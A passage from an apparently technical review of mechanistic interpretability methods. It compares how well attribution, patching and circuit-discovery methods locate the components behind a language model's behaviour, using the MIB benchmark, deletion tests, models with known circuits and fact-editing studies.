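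Im and colleagues held each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small network to make the probabilities under one prompt match those under the other by adding a vector, or edit, to the residual stream at every position after a middle layer. This avoided having to line up the tokens of two prompts of different lengths. In the DeepSeek model, the edits removed 47.8% of the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

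IG then divided this improvement among the individual edits by raising all of them together from zero to full strength in 16 steps. To test the scores, Im and colleagues took the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones from each response, removed each one separately, and reran the later layers. The median rank correlation between IG scores and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Edit size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so IG adds information beyond size. Relevance patching, another gradient-based method, gave 0.18 and 0.16.

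These correlations depend partly on the choice of edits. Half of the ten edits had extreme scores, so a method can do well just by separating a few important edits from typical ones. The correlation was lower when Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses. They suspect that noise has more influence there because most tokens have scores close to zero. IG seems useful for shortlisting positions, but less reliable for ranking the rest.

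Many of the highest scores were on whitespace, punctuation and the words of the question. If a kind of token has no special importance, about 5% of its occurrences should be in the top 5% of tokens by absolute score. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents and 23.1% of double line breaks were in that group. Full stops were close to the expected rate, at 5.2% in Gemma and 5.3% in DeepSeek. In DeepSeek, the clearest cases above that rate were words such as "wrong" (34.1%) and "user" (28.0%), so the evidence that IG gives high scores to uninformative tokens comes mainly from Gemma.

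Im and colleagues then tested these positions in the unedited models. They replaced activations from one prompt's run with those from the other's and measured how much of the KL divergence this removed. Patching only the whitespace tokens in Gemma removed 11.4%, and patching only the question in DeepSeek removed 11.3%. Patching both groups removed 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. These effects were about 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as those of patching the same number of random tokens.

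The patches confirm that IG found positions that carry some of the suggestion's influence. However, more than 80% of the divergence remained, so most of the influence must travel through other positions or depend on states that these patches did not change. It makes sense that the question matters, because it comes right after the suggestion in the prompt and its states can combine the two. The indents are more surprising, but they may matter because the model starts a new point there and has to choose what to write, so the state may contain a plan for the next line.

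According to Im and colleagues, two other studies from 2026 also found computation at filler tokens: Brauer and colleagues showed that models can reason over such tokens, and Baherwani and colleagues showed that adding them can improve performance on synthetic tasks. In these cases, the computation for a step happens at different tokens from the ones that state its content. Deleting or resampling whole sentences will not reveal this, since a new sentence usually comes with its own line break. Gradients and patches can reveal it, but only if the researcher scores every token, including whitespace and punctuation.

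## How can one tell which method has found the right place?

Nobody has a list of the tokens and components that an ordinary language model really uses, so researchers judge localisation methods against substitutes for the right answer. The common substitutes rest on different assumptions:

| Yardstick | What the researcher measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with single patches | How closely the scores match the effect of patching each component alone | A component's importance is its effect while everything else stays the same |
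| Deletion tests | How far the output falls without the top-scoring tokens (comprehensiveness) or with only those tokens (sufficiency) | The model processes the damaged text much as it processes ordinary text |
| Circuit faithfulness | How well the top-scoring connections work with corrupted activations everywhere else | The right components reproduce the behaviour by themselves |
| Known algorithm | Whether the top-scoring components are the ones trained to carry out a particular algorithm | Models with a built-in algorithm resemble ordinary ones |
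| Changing behaviour | Whether editing the located weights changes the output as intended | The best place to change a behaviour is the place that produces it |

A model with three heads shows how these yardsticks can disagree. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the metric is

F = 4 × (a OR b) + c

The clean output is 5. Noising a or b alone changes nothing, while noising c lowers the output by 1, so a method that perfectly predicts the effects of single patches ranks c first. But a circuit that contains only c has a faithfulness of 1/5 = 0.2, while one that contains only a has a faithfulness of 0.8. Deleting a and c together lowers the output by 1, while deleting a and b together lowers it by 4. A method that ranked a and b above c would do badly at predicting single patches but well on the faithfulness and joint deletion tests.

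### A shared benchmark for circuits

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks and metrics. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the tasks, models and corrupted prompts so that results can be compared. The tasks include IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

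In the circuit track, a method scores the model's components or connections. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, and measures the faithfulness of each. It summarises the results in two numbers:

CPR = area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size

CMD = area between that curve and 1

A good method has a high CPR (circuit performance ratio) or a low CMD (circuit–model distance). If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD 0.5. Faithfulness exceeds 1 when a circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely, so circuits that outperform the model get a higher CPR. CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does.

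Both numbers depend mostly on large circuits. Of the ten circuit sizes, the two that contain 20% and 50% of the edges account for 60% of the weight, while the six that contain 5% or less account for about 7%. A method that is unusually good at finding circuits small enough for a person to study would therefore gain little on either number.

The next table covers the three settings where exact patching of every edge was practical. The last column comes from a separate model with a known circuit.

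| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Qwen, colours | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, colours | AUROC on known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
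| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Across all settings, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average, and EAP was often close behind on CMD. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 but did much worse than the gradient methods on Qwen when measured by CMD. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, and these measurements may not predict the effect of changing many edges together, as with heads a and b above.

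Methods also do better when they resemble the test. MIB corrupts the edges outside a circuit with activations from a second prompt. On GPT-2's IOI task, EAP had a better CMD when it used such activations (0.03) than when it used average activations (0.29). On the model with a known circuit, however, average activations gave the higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.73. Methods that score whole components instead of edges did poorly on CMD in nearly every case, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges.

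MIB's circuits have no token positions, so this track can't show whether a method has found the right token. A second track comes closer because methods must find a particular variable in the model's state at a particular position. For example, suppose a model is adding 17 and 25, and a researcher replaces its "carry" with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero. If the method has found the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search (DAS) generally did best, but on this task it got only 65% of such cases right at its best layer in Llama.

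### Models with a known circuit

The last column of the table uses an idea from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in 2024 to carry out known algorithms. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model with a known circuit for IOI, so AUROC is the chance that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it.

Exact patching reached an AUROC of 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Having too few examples would normally move an AUROC towards 0.5 rather than below it, so the cause is probably more systematic. The result casts some doubt on treating exact patching as the ground truth, but it comes from one model and one task.

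Models with known circuits provide the only test here whose right answer doesn't depend on another localisation method. But these models were trained to have tidy circuits, and ordinary training may spread the same task over redundant components. The number of such models is also growing slowly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight model–task pairs to InterpBench to train a network that predicts circuits in models it has not seen. Its results are preliminary and do not establish that this works better than searching each model separately.

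### The leading entries since 2025

Three teams entered eight methods in a 2025 competition based on MIB's circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best CPR scores came from averaging EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. This raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2's IOI task, but only from 1.16 to 1.19 on Qwen's colour questions.

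Another team got especially good CMD scores by removing edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of prompts, and by choosing the remaining edges more carefully. On IOI, EAP-IG's CMD was already within a few hundredths of zero, so there was little room to improve. But on Llama's colour questions, the team's method had a CMD of 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

GIM, the method that changes the backward pass to account for interacting components, later reached an average CPR of 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Edin and colleagues found the two about equal on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching on Llama 3.1 had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. That result is somewhat optimistic because it is for the best of several variants.

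### One method, opposite verdicts

GIM looks like the best gradient method by CPR, but it predicted the effects of single patches less accurately than plain AtP in 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 comparisons. They also measured what share of the five heads with the largest true effects appeared in each method's own top five. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, the share was 87.6% with AtP and 74.8% with GIM. For Llama 3.1 on factual prompts, it was 46.2% with AtP and 24.4% with GIM.

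Zhang and Wang's five-step correction was far more accurate than GIM on single heads. But when they ran it on six MIB settings, its CPR was lower than GIM's published CPR in five and equal in the sixth.

One likely reason is that GIM estimates joint effects, which favours redundant heads like a and b in the example. Another, suggested by Edin and colleagues, is that GIM may mainly be better at separating helpful components from harmful ones. That would fit the tie on CMD, because MIB ranks scores by absolute value for CMD but keeps their signs for CPR.

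Even when methods are judged by their agreement with single patches, which one does better can depend on how the errors are summarised. On Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower median error than AtP over all attention heads. Most heads have tiny effects, so the median mainly reflects accuracy on heads of little interest. The error on the top five heads seems more relevant to localisation.

### Deleting tokens

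Deletion tests are the usual way to evaluate methods that attribute a model's output to input tokens. Edin and colleagues ran them with seven models on six text-classification and question-answering datasets, and GIM scored highest in most combinations of model and dataset. When Llama 3.2 1B answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, comprehensiveness was 0.69 for GIM, 0.20 for integrated gradients (IG) and 0.18 for gradient times input. In Gemma 2 2B, IG was much closer to GIM, at 0.51 against 0.59, while gradient times input scored only 0.09. A ranking from one model family may therefore not hold in another.

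To test Jacobian Scopes, Liu and colleagues set the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models and two datasets, one on predicting the last word of a passage and one on translating from German. The Fisher and Temperature versions significantly beat the older methods in 10 of 12 settings.

The margins were often small. On the passages with Llama 3.2 1B, Fisher and Temperature Scope both scored −1.32, compared with −1.30 for ordinary saliency, −1.28 for the norm version of gradient times input, −1.19 for IG and −0.26 for random deletion (more negative is better). It is still surprising that they did so well, because neither uses the correct token, whose probability the test measures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that move the whole distribution are usually the ones its likely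 predictions depend on.

IG's results varied more. It was less than half as good as gradient times input on the passages with Gemma 3 1B, but it had the best score of all on translation with Gemma 3 4B. Some of the damage in this test may come from the unnatural zero vectors rather than the missing information.

Pramanik and colleagues report much larger differences for HETA. They used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which disturb the input according to the tokens' scores instead of deleting a fixed share of tokens. On a test of long-range dependencies with GPT-J, HETA's soft comprehensiveness was 10.3, compared with 1.87 for IG and 2.05 for the best competitor. However, HETA's score includes the measured effect of masking each token, so computing it already involves something close to the test. The comparison shows that interventions help to predict other interventions,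 but it is weak evidence for the curvature term.

Pramanik and colleagues also joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a science question, and subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the passage. With GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and IG scored −0.34. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers describe the attributions as summing to one, which would keep HETA's score between −1 and 1. If the scores are percentages, HETA put only about five percentage points more weight on the evidence than on the story. The researchers also assume that the model uses the evidence a reader would use.

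### How well could any predictor do?

A low correlation between attribution scores and the effects of an intervention can result from the choice of intervention. If two replacements for the same token, such as "Mary" and "Anna" in the IOI sentence, have different effects, no single score for that token can match both.

Jin, Dong and Li measured this disagreement in *RIFT* (October 2026), using 576 prompts. Most were synthetic lookups, such as finding the letter listed after "river", and the rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt they chose 12 tokens, replaced each one twice, each time with a different random token of the same kind, and recorded how much the answer's score changed. The two sets of effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset.

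The paper's own method, RIFT, scores a token by the strongest single route of attention from it to the answer position, without using gradients. It predicted the effects of one replacement with a correlation of 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the agreement between two replacements. A correlation of 0.6 looks much better compared with that agreement than with a perfect correlation of 1.

The agreement between two replacements is a useful reference point, but it is lower than the true ceiling because both measurements are noisy. If they correlate at 0.64 and their noise is independent, as is usually assumed, a predictor that gave each token's exact average effect would correlate with a single replacement at √0.64 = 0.8. For these datasets, the same calculation puts the ceiling at roughly 0.77 to 0.84, so RIFT has more room to improve than its percentages suggest. Jin and colleagues roughly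 estimate that averaging the two replacements raises the ceiling to between 0.86 and 0.91.

Measured against that average, gradient times input scored only 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic prompts, while RIFT scored 0.52 to 0.63. Noise in the replacements can't explain the gradient's low score. Much of RIFT's success comes from separating the relevant entries from filler. On the same prompts, a simple indicator of which tokens belong to the relevant entries scored 0.65 to 0.70, although it requires knowing in advance which entries are relevant. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the models at most four billion parameters, so the ceiling for long reasoning texts may be quite different.

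### Does the method find the same place twice?

A circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and another sample may give a different circuit. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet made this argument about EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). According to Zhang and Wang, the paper documented instability when the prompts or the method's settings varied. The competition entry described by Arad and colleagues addressed one form of this problem by resampling the training prompts and keeping only edges with a consistent sign.

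A search can be unstable even when the circuits it finds are faithful. In the three-head example, the circuits {a, c} and {b, c} both have a faithfulness of 1 but share only one head, so a small change in the prompts could decide which one a search returns. Real models may have the same property. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues showing that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

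A high faithfulness score therefore supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient for a task, but not that the model does the task only there. Studies would help by reporting how much their circuits overlap across resampled and reworded prompts. A component that appears in nearly all of these circuits is a much safer finding than one that appears in half.

### From location to control

The most practical test is whether knowing the location helps someone change the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes a common approach called locate-then-update, in which researchers find the components critical to a task and then update them. Meng and colleagues edited facts this way, and their success seemed to support the location they had found with causal tracing.

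*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where causal tracing shows a large effect, as they should if tracing finds where a model stores the fact. It found almost no relation between the two. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing showed little effect, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did.

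They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In one variant, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even though noise had corrupted the subject, which is much closer to what causal tracing measures. The tracing results were related to editing success in this variant, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

These results count mainly against the inference that knowing where a model recalls a fact tells you where to edit it. Tracing measures whether restoring an original state brings back the original answer, while an edit changes weights to produce a new answer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition can override a fact even from a layer that contributed little to recalling it. The circuit search in *Navigating by Old Maps* has the same limitation. It looks for a small circuit whose predictions stay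 close to the full model's, and this objective does not measure what happens when training changes the circuit's weights.

But if edits work at many layers, a successful edit at the traced layer is poor evidence that this layer stores the fact, which weakens the support for Meng and colleagues' account. The weak relation in the editing variant that resembled tracing is also harder to explain by the different goals of editing and tracing.

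Someone who wants to change a model by training it should probably measure sensitivity to the weights directly, as Stoehr and colleagues did for memorised paragraphs. They also compared the weights they chose with a random set. Without such a comparison, a successful edit shows that the chosen place works, but not that finding it was necessary.
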